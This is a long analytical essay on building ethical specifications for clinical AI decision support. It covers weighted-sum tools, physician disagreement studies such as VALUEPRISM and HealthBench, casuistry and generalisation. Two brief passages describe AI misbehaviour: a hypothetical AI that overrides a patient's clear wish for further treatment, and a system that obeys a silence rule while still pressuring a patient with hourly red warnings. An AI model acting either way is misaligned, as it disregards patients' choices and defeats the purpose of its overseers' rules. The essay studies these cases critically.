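Multi-criteria decision analysis leaves value choices to the user and combines them with simple arithmetic. *Towards Integrating the Principlist and Casuist Approaches to Ethical Decisions via Multi-Criterial Support* (Kaltoft, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works in an online tool called Annalisa. The user chooses the criteria, rates each option on each criterion, and gives each criterion a weight. For each option, the tool multiplies the ratings by the weights and adds up the results. The user can then revise the numbers, but sees the new scores only after confirming the changes, which makes it harder to adjust the weights to get an answer they already wanted.

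The example is written from the professional's perspective. A close relative of a seriously ill patient asks a nurse about the prognosis, and the nurse must either disclose it or deny knowing anything significant. The criteria, weighted by the nurse, are the four principles plus truth-telling and confidentiality. A value-flexible system would use the same method, but the criteria would be outcomes that matter to the patient, weighted by the patient.

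In an invented example, two patients, Ruth and Joan, have the same advanced cancer. Each can expect to live 16 months with chemotherapy or 8 months with comfort care. The designer scores length of life as a fraction of 20 months, so chemotherapy scores 0.8 and comfort care scores 0.4. For comfort, chemotherapy scores 0.3 and comfort care scores 0.9. Ruth gives length of life a weight of 0.7 and comfort a weight of 0.3, while Joan does the reverse.

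| Treatment | Length of life | Comfort | Ruth's total | Joan's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Comfort care | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Ruth's total for chemotherapy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so chemotherapy ranks first for her and comfort care ranks first for Joan, even though their medical estimates are identical. The two treatments tie when length of life has a weight of 0.6. This is worth showing to Ruth because a slightly different answer, if she were asked on a bad day, could reverse her ranking.

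Weights can still misrepresent what a patient wants. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, who prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she hopes to see her granddaughter, who is not yet born. A weighted sum counts every extra month in favour of chemotherapy, but she cares mainly about living until the birth. If neither treatment was likely to keep her alive until then, or if both were, she might well choose comfort. Her doctor can find this out only by asking why she wants more time.

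People's answers to general questions about values predict little about how they judge specific cases. Kaltoft and colleagues describe a study in which Page measured the weight people gave to six ethical principles in the abstract. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 25%, and beneficence received 15%. But the weights did not correlate significantly with the same people's judgements about four specific cases. Kaltoft and colleagues conclude that users should set the weights afresh for each case.

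That finding is awkward for systems that collect preferences in advance. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes "structured patient preference profiles" for AI that may soon make clinical decisions with little human oversight. A profile would combine advance directives, surveys of the patient's values and an optional questionnaire about her ethical outlook. Bisson and colleagues also want real-time feedback to keep the profile up to date, which partly addresses Page's point.

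Their own fictional scenario shows another gap. A 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer has exhausted two lines of treatment and clearly wants a third, whatever the prognosis. The AI has this information and recommends palliative care anyway. In a second version, it gives him the treatment, which has severe side effects, and he dies. A profile would change nothing in either version, because the system already has a record of what he wants. It lacks a rule for how much weight to give his wish against the expected harm.

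Bisson and colleagues report no trial of the profiles. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to run one. Researchers who study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that explain the options, already measure value-congruence, which is how well a patient's treatment matches what she says matters to her. A hospital could compare value-congruence between patients who used a value-flexible system and those who did not. Someone other than the system would need to ask patients about their values, because otherwise a system that misunderstood a patient would score well for acting on its misunderstanding.

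### Doubts about software in ethical decisions

Many doctors and ethicists question whether software should take part in such decisions at all. In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) collected arguments for and against from 44 publications. Most of these discuss either METHAD or the Patient Preference Predictor, a proposed program that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

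Supporters of software that predicts a patient's treatment preferences mostly appeal to autonomy. Relatives often guess a patient's wishes wrongly, and a better prediction would get more patients the treatment they would have chosen. Opponents also appeal to autonomy, objecting that the software reduces a person to the statistics of her group. Some opponents also doubt that it would predict more accurately than relatives, because people's preferences are unstable. The two sides also disagree about the effect on relatives, since a prediction might relieve them of a heavy burden or add to their distress by contradicting them. Most of the arguments about justice are against the software, which could reproduce existing biases or be used to save a hospital money.

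Several of these disputes are about facts that a trial could settle, such as whether the program predicts better than a spouse does, but researchers had hardly begun to settle them. Only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research, and of the five tools they discuss, only METHAD had even reached the prototype stage.

For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), Benzinger, Epping and colleagues surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany, who often treat patients unable to decide for themselves. The doctors read about a future hospital program that predicts such a patient's preferences from her medical record, for use when she has no valid advance directive and nobody knows much about her wishes. They then rated statements on a five-point scale.

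The respondents were sceptical overall but did not reject the program. In their written comments, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones. However, 146 feared that decisions would become less human, 55 that doctors would rely on the program too much, and 46 that it would be wrong. One wrote that "a decision based on demographic data is precisely not an individual one". Another feared discrimination against disabled people, who often want full treatment.

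The doctors viewed human ethics consultation more favourably, and about 82% had it at their hospitals. Some valued it because it makes a team stop and ask whether the patient would want what they are doing. This result is a reason not to use software to skip the conversation. It is less relevant to a tool for patients who can speak for themselves, because the survey described a program that predicts preferences rather than asking for them. The survey also included no patients.

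The German Medical Association's central ethics commission takes a position close to McDougall's. In its 2021 statement, *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz*, the commission says that decision-support systems should supply information for a joint decision by doctor and patient. According to Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) in *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, the commission also says that patients must be told about the system's risks and benefits and agree to its use, and that doctors may not hand responsibility over to it.

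Ziethmann and colleagues find the statement vague about what patients have to understand and who should teach them. They also find it inconsistent, because one passage allows AI to replace a medical decision if the patient explicitly consents, while the rest treats AI only as support. Another difficulty is that patients can agree to the use of a system without choosing its values. For example, a patient could consent to Watson for Oncology without learning that it ranked her treatments by survival.

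Patients took part in two workshops on DECIDE, a Dutch system that predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke in people under 50. Family doctors would use it to screen their patients (Krom and Villalobos, *Formative ethical analysis*, 2023). Krom, van de Pavert and Villalobos-Quesada (*Combining guidance ethics and the capability approach*, 2025) brought patients together with designers, family doctors, ethicists and lawyers, and took extra care in the second workshop to include people who have trouble with reading or numbers.

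The workshops followed a method called guidance ethics. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the method based on its own workshops on a different tool. Participants first learn what the technology does. They then list the people it affects, its likely effects and the values at stake, and finally propose changes to the technology, its surroundings and the way people use it. The method explores disagreements without seeking consensus, so it suits the view that values differ from person to person.

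DECIDE's designers wanted it to promote shared decisions, but the participants expected it to affect them mostly negatively. They warned of stigma, and one imagined panicking if the doctor called about a raised risk of a heart attack. Krom and colleagues add that the same call might push someone to make changes they had long postponed, so not every unpleasant effect needs preventing. These were predictions about a system that was still in development in June 2025, according to WeLL's *Reporting of the project DECIDE-VerA*, but they are a good reason to doubt that more information automatically gives patients more control.

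### Values in the options, outcomes and wording

Even when a system lets the patient set the weights, its designer has already made some value choices. In the example of Ruth and Joan, the designer decided that 20 months of life would score 1. If the designer had chosen 40 months instead, the scores for length of life would have fallen to 0.4 and 0.2. With the same weights, Ruth's totals would have been 0.37 for chemotherapy and 0.41 for comfort care, reversing her ranking although neither her values nor the medical facts had changed. A better system would ask her about a concrete trade, such as whether eight more months would be worth the side effects of chemotherapy, because her answer would not depend on a scale she never saw.

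The list of outcomes matters just as much. In the religious variant of the refusal case, suppose the system lets the patient weigh only survival and side effects. Because she can't include her belief, the system will rank the antibiotic first unless she pretends to care mostly about side effects. The list of options can cause the same harm if it leaves out a treatment her belief allows.

Wording also influences people's choices. "Thirty in 100 patients die without the antibiotic" and "70 in 100 survive without it" give the same estimate, but the first is more alarming. If a language model writes the summary, its biases may affect which information comes first.

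Defenders of the view can accept all this and still have a good case. A designer can show both versions of a risk, let patients add outcomes, and test whether a change of scale alters the ranking. These choices are also easier to inspect than a fixed preference for survival inside a ranking. But the defenders can't claim that the system is neutral. The designers of the urban simulation that McDougall cites distinguished the values their system deliberately supported from those it left to each group. A value-flexible medical system likewise supports one value for everybody, the patient's control over her own treatment.

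### Patients who cannot state their preferences

Value-flexible design handles the rumour variant surprisingly well. The patient may say that she wants above all to survive but still refuse the antibiotic. A ranking calculated from her own weights and the correct risks puts the antibiotic first. Her refusal conflicts with that ranking, which gives the clinician a reason to ask what she has heard about the drug.

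In the capacity variant, the patient is too drowsy to give meaningful weights. The usual substitutes are weak. Benzinger and colleagues note in their survey that advance directives are often missing or too vague for the situation, and that relatives frequently misjudge what the patient would want. A preference predictor might do better on average, but it estimates what people like her choose, and she may be an exception. It seems reasonable for the relatives and doctors to treat a prediction as one piece of evidence, and to drop it as soon as somebody finds out what she actually wanted.

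Other patients can decide but don't yet know what they want, or would rather not choose. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes a doctor who supplies information while the patient supplies the values from one who helps the patient work out what her values are. Sliders suit the first kind of doctor, but a frightened patient who has just learned she has cancer may set them almost at random and probably needs the second kind.

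Some patients hand the decision to their doctors. *How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team*, a study of four head and neck cancer centres in England, accepts that this can be justified, but adds that the team must make sure the patient isn't delegating because she feels powerless or lacks information. A value-flexible system should therefore let her decline to answer questions about her values. If she does, it needs either default weights, which someone must choose, or an instruction to show no ranking.

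### What still needs a specification

Leaving the weights open removes one part of the ethical specification and makes several others more important. For the refusal case, a hospital might write:

- List every lawful option, including no treatment, and state the risk of death for each both as deaths and as survivors.
- Do not rank the options until the clinician has recorded what matters to the patient, in her own words as well as in weights.
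- If her weights favour a treatment that she refuses, advise the clinician to ask why, and do not treat the ranking as a reason to override her.
- If her capacity is in doubt, advise an assessment before using her weights.

Testers could check each of these with a scenario. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* similarly turns shared decision-making into observable requirements, such as disclosing the AI's influence, asking patients directly for their preferences, and letting people contest the output.

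The hospital would still have to decide what goes on this list by one of the other methods. Clinicians and ethicists could judge cases to decide how drowsy a patient must be before her weights stop counting, and the rule against overriding a competent refusal could come from the professional code. Patients' weights also can't be used to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, because each patient's weights rank only her own options.

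## Do clinicians agree enough to supply a specification?

Clinicians may disagree about how drowsy a patient must be before her stated preferences stop counting. Such disagreement is a problem for deriving a specification from judged cases or having experts write it as rules, because both methods need experts who agree or a fair way to settle their differences. It matters less for a professional code, whose authors settled their differences before publishing it, and for value-flexible systems, which let each patient set the weights.

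### Twenty-five physicians and 50 dilemmas

The most detailed evidence comes from VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues' set of 50 dilemmas and their method for analysing the answers. Each dilemma describes a patient and offers two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain, and her parents want doctors to continue all treatment. The doctors must either insert a new central line and continue intensive care, or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable. Hospital policy and state law permit both.

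Physicians rejected more than half of the candidate dilemmas, often because the answer depended more on medical evidence than on values, or because the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority settled it. They rejected others as contrived.

Twenty-five US physicians, from residents to emeritus professors, answered all 50 dilemmas without seeing each other's answers. They were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so they may not represent US physicians in general.

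Two people who chose between two options by tossing coins would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement within a group, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of pairs who agree and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the proportion expected to agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.244. If chance agreement is 50%, two physicians would have chosen the same recommendation about 62% of the time. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option received more than 70% of the votes.

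Entropy measures how evenly the answers to one dilemma divide. With two options, it is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split equally. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. In about a quarter of the dilemmas the vote was 16 to 9 or closer, and in another quarter it was 22 to 3 or more one-sided.

The team tested the 12 language models in January 2026. Eleven of them had a median entropy of zero, which means that in at least half of the dilemmas each model gave the same recommendation all ten times it was asked. Rewording the dilemmas changed few of their answers. On average, the correlation between how much a model's answers to a dilemma varied and how much physicians disagreed about it was almost exactly zero. A clinician therefore can't tell from the consistency of a model's answers whether her colleagues would give the same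 advice.

### Inferring priorities from choices

People's stated values often differ from their decisions, so Chandak and colleagues inferred each participant's priorities from the choices they made. For each principle, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference, *Δ*, between −2 and +2. If *p* is the proportion of answers that favour the first option, the formula is

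ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>A</sub>*Δ*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*Δ*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>*Δ*<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>*Δ*<sub>J</sub>

The left side, called the logit or log-odds, is 0 when the vote is even. The method estimates the four weights, one each for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

In a simplified refusal case, accepting the refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, continuing to press the patient does the opposite, and the other two principles are not at stake. *Δ*<sub>A</sub> is then 2 and *Δ*<sub>B</sub> is −2. If 14 of 25 physicians would accept the refusal, the log-odds are ln(14/11), or 0.24, so 2*w*<sub>A</sub> − 2*w*<sub>B</sub> = 0.24, and autonomy's weight exceeds beneficence's by 0.12. One case gives only this difference, but with 50 cases that have different scores, a computer can find the four weights that best fit all the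 answers.

The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%, with each share proportional to *e*<sup>*w*/0.262</sup>. The team chose 0.262 by testing the method on 500 simulated decision-makers with known priorities. A weight difference of 0.12 makes autonomy's share about 1.6 times as large as beneficence's.

As a group, the physicians gave autonomy a 43.7% share, beneficence 28.6%, non-maleficence 14.8% and justice 12.9%. Individual physicians gave autonomy anywhere from 17% to 81%. These figures are rough, because each rests on only 50 answers, and only 11 of the 25 physicians had priorities that differed significantly from equal weights. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians as a group, from 31.2% for Gemini 3 Pro down to 6.1% for GPT-5.2. Even so, eight of the models were no further from the group's priorities than individual physicians often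 were. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tested in July, gave autonomy 12.0%.

Nobody should use these shares as a specification. When the formula is run backwards for the simplified refusal case, the group's shares predict that 56% of physicians would accept the refusal, and GPT-5.2's shares give only 22%. Yet accepting the religious patient's refusal is the usual answer in medical ethics, and the professional codes support it. The formula underestimates agreement here because its weights come from dilemmas without an obvious answer. Its only inputs are the scores for each principle, which could be the same in the rumour variant. Like the weighted sum that Anderson and colleagues rejected, it can't treat an informed refusal as final.

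The scores are open to dispute, since eight physicians who relabelled the options agreed only 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement, was 0.527. All eight had helped to build or approve the dilemmas, so outsiders might agree even less. With the new scores, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same ranking of all four principles.

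This is a problem for any rule stated in terms of principles. Suppose a hospital adopts the rule "when autonomy and beneficence conflict, follow autonomy". Some clinicians will reject the rule, and those who accept it may still disagree about whether the two principles conflict in a given patient's case. It would be better to write rules about things clinicians can check, such as whether anyone has told the patient her risk of death, and to cite principles only as the reasons for those rules.

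### Agreement outside VALUEPRISM

The physicians who graded answers for HealthBench had the narrower task of deciding whether an answer met a written criterion. OpenAI reported that they agreed 55% to 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement would be expected by chance, because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Nearly all cases had only two graders, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is therefore somewhat below 0.4.

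Very little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing information mattered more. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. This is encouraging for scenario writers, who can add missing facts but can't remove medical uncertainty. For example, longer descriptions would probably prevent some disagreement over Mitsuyama and colleagues' 18-word scenarios. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

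Physicians also disagree about ethics questions that they don't consider especially hard. For *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues had three models write multiple-choice questions on topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. Twelve physicians from several countries rated the questions as moderately complex but agreed on only 55.9% of the answers, while the models agreed with each other on 76.8%. The physicians were split, for example, on whether to keep an adolescent's questions about sexual health confidential, while the models all gave the same answer. Soffer and colleagues suggest that this consistency could make models useful as ethics consultants. But consistency helps only if the shared answer is right, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

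Ethics consultants also vary widely on end-of-life cases when they answer separately, though discussion may reduce the variation. Shimizu, Higa and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues*, gave the same two simulated cases to ethics consultation teams at 12 experienced Japanese hospitals. The teams' conclusions were broadly similar but differed in detail. Many stressed building a relationship with the patient and family and finding out what the patient wanted or would have wanted before deciding what to do. That advice is sound, but a specification also needs the details on which the hospitals differed.

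Consultants don't draw on a common literature either. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, describes the results of *On What Grounds?* (2025), a survey of 95 ethics consultants and educators. They named 451 references they used in their work, and 315 of these were each named by only one person.

The answer depends partly on which experts are asked. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey of 824 US bioethicists, found that their general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues. Gregg (2024) reports in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* that half of them think it permissible for clinicians to assist in a death that the patient initiates. A hospital that picked five bioethicists could get a majority for either side by chance.

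### What to do when experts disagree

The simplest remedy is to follow the majority. Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which 25 physicians vote 14 to 11. If each patient sees one of these physicians at random, about 560 will hear one recommendation and 440 the other. If the hospital's software adopts the majority's answer and the physicians follow it, all 1,000 will hear a recommendation that 11 of the 25 would have advised against. A second opinion won't help if the second doctor uses the same software. And if just two of the 14 had voted the other way, all 1,000 patients would have heard the opposite advice.

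Without the software, a patient's advice depends on who is on duty, which does nothing to respect her values. Majority rule removes that arbitrariness, but a hospital can also remove it without imposing a disputed answer. The table compares the four main remedies on a one-sided vote and a close one.

| Remedy | Vote of 22 to 3 | Vote of 14 to 11 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Majority's advice | Majority's advice | Imposes a disputed answer on every patient |
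| Abstain when experts are split | Majority's advice | No recommendation | Gives no help where clinicians may most want it |
| Show both options | Both, with reasons | Both, with reasons | Takes time, even when nearly everyone agrees |
| Specify only where agreement is high | Majority's advice | Whatever the system does by default | Leaves a disputed choice to the developer |

A system that abstains has to recognise the scenarios on which experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best method would pick out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. VALUEPRISM showed that variation in the models' own answers is not a reliable guide either. For now, finding the disputed scenarios requires asking physicians. Abstaining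 also leaves the clinician with a decision she may have to make within the hour.

Showing both options gives the clinician more information. The system could set out the reasons for each and report that the panel voted 14 to 11, and the clinician could then ask the patient which reasons matter to them. In VALUEPRISM, models already typically mentioned most of the principles on both sides before choosing. But when the team removed the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one option in 99% of their answers, so a developer would have to tell them explicitly not to. Showing both options works less well when the patient can't take part and nobody knows what they would want.

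Specifying only the scenarios on which experts agree is risky on its own. With a threshold of 70%, the VALUEPRISM panel would supply advice for 26 of the 50 dilemmas, and up to seven of the 25 physicians could still object to any piece of it. With a threshold of 22 votes out of 25, the panel would cover only about a quarter of the dilemmas. A language model would still give advice on the dilemmas left out, usually the same advice every time. The specification therefore needs an instruction for disputed scenarios too.

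The most sensible approach is probably for the system to give a recommendation where agreement is high and show both options elsewhere. Experts who disagree about the best response may still agree that some responses are wrong. For instance, a panel might split over whether to ask the religious patient once more tomorrow, but agree that nobody should give her the antibiotic without her consent. The specification can include that prohibition and let the clinician decide whether to ask again.

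### Do routine scenarios divide clinicians less?

An obvious objection is that researchers choose dilemmas because they divide people. Chandak and colleagues wanted cases without a widely accepted answer, and their reviewers rejected any that could be settled by the patient's capacity to decide. They would probably have rejected the religious variant of the refusal case for that reason. Soffer and colleagues told their models to write ambiguous questions. Low agreement on such cases is weak evidence about agreement on the refusals that a hospital sees every week.

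The evidence from routine medicine only partly supports this objection. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice by electronic message. Specialists rated the appropriateness of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale, with three ratings per action. For actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Being within two points is a generous definition of agreement, and the figure excludes actions in the uncertain middle of the scale. The ratings also concerned clinical benefit and harm, with no separate question about ethics.

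*From risk classification to clinical action* suggests that clinicians agree more about a patient's condition than about what to do. Five experts assessed 20 cases of diabetic patients at risk of foot ulcers, and all gave the same risk category and screening frequency in every case. All five agreed on where and how urgently to refer the patient in only 11 cases, with a kappa of about 0.57. This agreement is much higher than that among the physicians in VALUEPRISM, but the experts still split three to two on five cases. They resolved their disagreements before fixing the reference answers, so the final answers do not show that there had been any.

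None of these studies measured agreement on routine ethical scenarios. To do so, researchers could take every refusal of treatment in several months of a hospital's records, not just the difficult ones, and describe each, including the patient's reasons and understanding. Two separate panels of clinicians would then rate each possible response on the nine-point scale. Ratings are more informative than votes because they show whether the 11 who lose a vote think the winning response is wrong or merely second best.

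Some clinicians should rate the same scenarios again a few weeks later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If clinicians are equally inconsistent about refusals, some of the disagreement between them is due to chance, and averaging more ratings would reduce it. The panels should then discuss the disputed scenarios and rate them once more, to show how much disagreement remains after they have heard each other's reasons.

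The researchers would need to report raw agreement as well as kappa, because kappa can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of models against professional codes, one label made up 98.2% of the ratings on one scale. Kappa was zero on that scale, although even the two raters who agreed least gave the same label 94.9% of the time. A similar statistic failed altogether in *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, where five experts all rated one recommendation 8 or 9 out of 9. In a study of routine refusals, near-unanimity would be the most important finding, but a reader who saw only kappa could mistake it for disagreement.

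If both panels were almost unanimous on nine in ten refusals, clinicians could supply most of the specification, and the hospital would need to show both options only for the remaining one in ten. If the panels divided as often as the VALUEPRISM physicians did, a specification drawn from either panel would depend mostly on who its members were.

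## Do decisions on chosen scenarios carry over to new patients?

Even a unanimous panel settles only the scenarios it discusses. The next patient who refuses an antibiotic will differ in some way from every patient in those scenarios, and the system must treat some of those differences as important and ignore the rest.

Suppose a hospital describes each refusal of treatment by ten yes-or-no features: whether the infection threatens the patient's life, whether it is contagious, and whether she has capacity, knows the risk, believes something false about the drug, refuses on religious grounds, has a psychiatric diagnosis, has refused before, has a relative at the bedside, and has an advance directive. Each feature doubles the number of possible cases, so there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. A panel that spent 15 minutes on each would need 256 hours. By comparison, VALUEPRISM has 50 dilemmas,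 and METHAD's team collected 69 cases.

A few judged cases therefore have to represent many others. Philosophers debated what justifies this generalisation long before anyone wanted to put the answer into software.

### What a judged case can teach

Casuistry is reasoning by analogy from settled cases, much as common-law judges reason from precedents. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, the ethicist identifies the structure of a case and the arguments that apply to any case of that kind. She then places the case in a series of similar cases and compares it with a paradigm, a case whose answer is clear.

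A patient might refuse an antibiotic because her sister died of an allergic reaction to it. Her belief about her sister is true, but she greatly overestimates her own risk. Her refusal looks like a mistake to correct when compared with the rumour variant of the refusal case, but like a firm decision to respect when compared with the religious variant. Strong's *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* discusses the objection that a different paradigm gives a different conclusion, and favours comparing each case with at least two paradigms. After making both comparisons, the clinician would probably explain the real risk and offer another drug, then accept the refusal if the patient still couldn't face treatment.

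A system that worked by analogy would need clear cases on both sides of every ethical boundary and a way to measure how similar a new case is to them. That measure would contain much of the ethical judgment. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* points out that Jonsen and Toulmin's case-based method relies on practical wisdom, and that people who disagree about the goods at stake are unlikely to reach consensus by examining cases.

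The description of a case may also contain part of the answer. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, doubts that facts alone can yield a judgement, because people interpret cases using values they already hold. The philosopher Hanson replies that Beauchamp separates facts and values too sharply. Whoever is right, a system given a scenario that mentions a "false rumour" doesn't have to work out that the rumour is false, whereas a real patient's notes may record only that she declines.

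Specification starts from a norm and narrows it until it fits the case. Henry Richardson set out the method in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). "Respect a patient's refusal" might become "respect an adult's refusal if she has capacity and understands what will probably happen without treatment". The "unless" clauses of SLEEC rules narrow norms in a similar way. On this view, scenarios show where a norm needs narrowing, and the system then applies the narrowed norm to everyone who fits its wording. It will produce an answer for the patient whose sister died, but that answer will depend on how somebody happened to define "understands".

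In reflective equilibrium, a method Anderson and colleagues took from Rawls, a panel revises its principles and its verdicts on cases in light of each other. No verdict is permanent, because a new patient's case may show that the panel misjudged an old scenario. A hospital that uses this method has to record the panel's reasons as well as its verdicts, and be willing to reopen settled scenarios.

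The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that each of the four principles is little more than a heading for a loose collection of considerations, and that no theory connects the four or settles conflicts between them. If they are right, labelling two cases "autonomy against beneficence" is no reason to treat them alike. Beauchamp accepts that resolving conflicts takes judgement, as it does in law, and thinks principles should limit that judgement without replacing it. This is a fair defence of the principles as a guide for people, who can supply that judgement, but software needs to be given the judgement as well as the principles.

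Meier and Hein (2023) explain in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* that they based METHAD on the four principles partly because these provide decision factors common to many types of case. Without such factors, a verdict about chemotherapy could not help decide a case about a blood transfusion. But METHAD's agreement with experts varied widely between types of unseen case, so shared factors did not guarantee that decisions would carry over.

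Jonathan Dancy raises a more fundamental objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, arguing that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or make no difference. Reasons for belief work this way too. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

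Generalists, who hold that moral thought depends on principles, can try to build the exceptions into the principle. For example, they might say that a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, somebody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy sees no obvious end to the list. He rejects the inference that a feature that mattered in one case must matter in another, but he still thinks people can learn from past cases, because the feature might matter again and is worth checking.

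A system that followed Dancy could show a clinician similar cases and suggest what to look for, but it could not derive a verdict from them. In *The four principles* (2012), Page reported a mismatch between the weights people gave the principles in general and their judgements of particular cases, which fits Dancy's view. She suggested, in a passage quoted by Kaltoft and colleagues, that the details of a case may "re-weight" the principles.

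### When a few cases can stand for many

The simplest way to reduce the number of cases from 1,024 is to assume that most features are irrelevant. If only three of the ten features matter, there are eight kinds of case, and a panel could judge them all in an afternoon.

It also helps to assume that a given feature always counts toward the same decision. If experts accept an informed refusal when the patient's life is at stake, they should accept it when less is at stake. Combined with MedEthEx's four training cases, this assumption determines the decision in 16 of the 18 possible cases without any machine learning. The other two are refusals that are not fully autonomous, where treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life. The program sensibly advises trying again in both, though the four verdicts do not require it.

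The table tries these assumptions on the refusal case.

| Added fact | Religious variant | Rumour variant | Capacity variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection is more dangerous | No change, once she knows the risk | Stronger reason to correct her and ask again | Stronger reason to assess her at once |
| She has refused three times | Some further sign that her decision is settled | Little weight until she knows the truth | Little weight, since her reasons keep changing |
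| Her husband is at the bedside | Usually irrelevant | He may help to correct the rumour, or may believe it too | He may know what she would want |

Danger is never a reason to press her less in any variant, but the effect of the husband's presence varies. His presence is usually irrelevant in the religious variant, but if he answered every question for her, it would be a reason to doubt that the refusal was hers. A panel that judged only the religious variant could reasonably drop his presence from the list of features, and the system would then fail to suggest asking him in the capacity variant.

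Dancy describes a reply from some generalists, who hold that a core of reasons always counts the same way and that other reasons vary because they depend on the core. The effect of the husband's presence varies, but whether the decision is the patient's own may always count in the same direction. If so, verdicts carry over well when the inputs are features such as "free from pressure" and badly when they are features such as "husband present". However, software can detect the second kind much more easily.

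Software testers have the same problem with combinations. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei rely on the observation that most faults come from interactions between only a few settings. Ten on-off settings form 120 triples with eight combinations each, or 960 in total. Kuhn shows that 13 well-chosen tests include all 960. In *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn compared applications with failure data and found no fault that needed more than six interacting settings.

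A hospital could use such a set of 13 patients to look for faults, but it should not expect to find them all. Suppose the system wrongly presses a patient only when she has capacity, knows the risk, refuses on religious grounds and has a psychiatric diagnosis. Any four features have 16 combinations, and 13 tests can include at most 13 of them, so the set could easily miss this one. Correct advice for those 13 patients also would not establish the right advice for the other 1,011, so the method is better suited to testing a finished specification than to writing one.

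### Following a rule against its purpose

Even a patient who clearly falls under a rule may get advice that the rule's authors never intended. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule has countless valid interpretations, including some its authors would reject. In their view, more precise wording cannot remove the problem. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, so a further rule for interpreting the first would itself need interpreting.

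One of their examples comes from American football. Players invented the "flying wedge", in which the team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it at first, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and made the game a contest of brute strength. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and people may not have realised how much they valued these until the wedge threatened them. Tax law develops in the same way, with a new rule for each new way of avoiding tax.

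The silence rule for the refusal case, which forbids the system from repeating its recommendation within 24 hours, has a similar weakness. A system could obey the rule and still display the religious patient's risk of death in red every hour, which would put the clinician under the same pressure that the rule was meant to prevent.

Badea and Artus think the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world and its ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. A language model that reads the rule and writes its own advice has much more room to reinterpret the rule than a fixed alert does. Badea and Artus would limit a machine's power to what its moral reasoning can handle, and they mention the view that an adviser is the most powerful kind of machine that is safe to start with.

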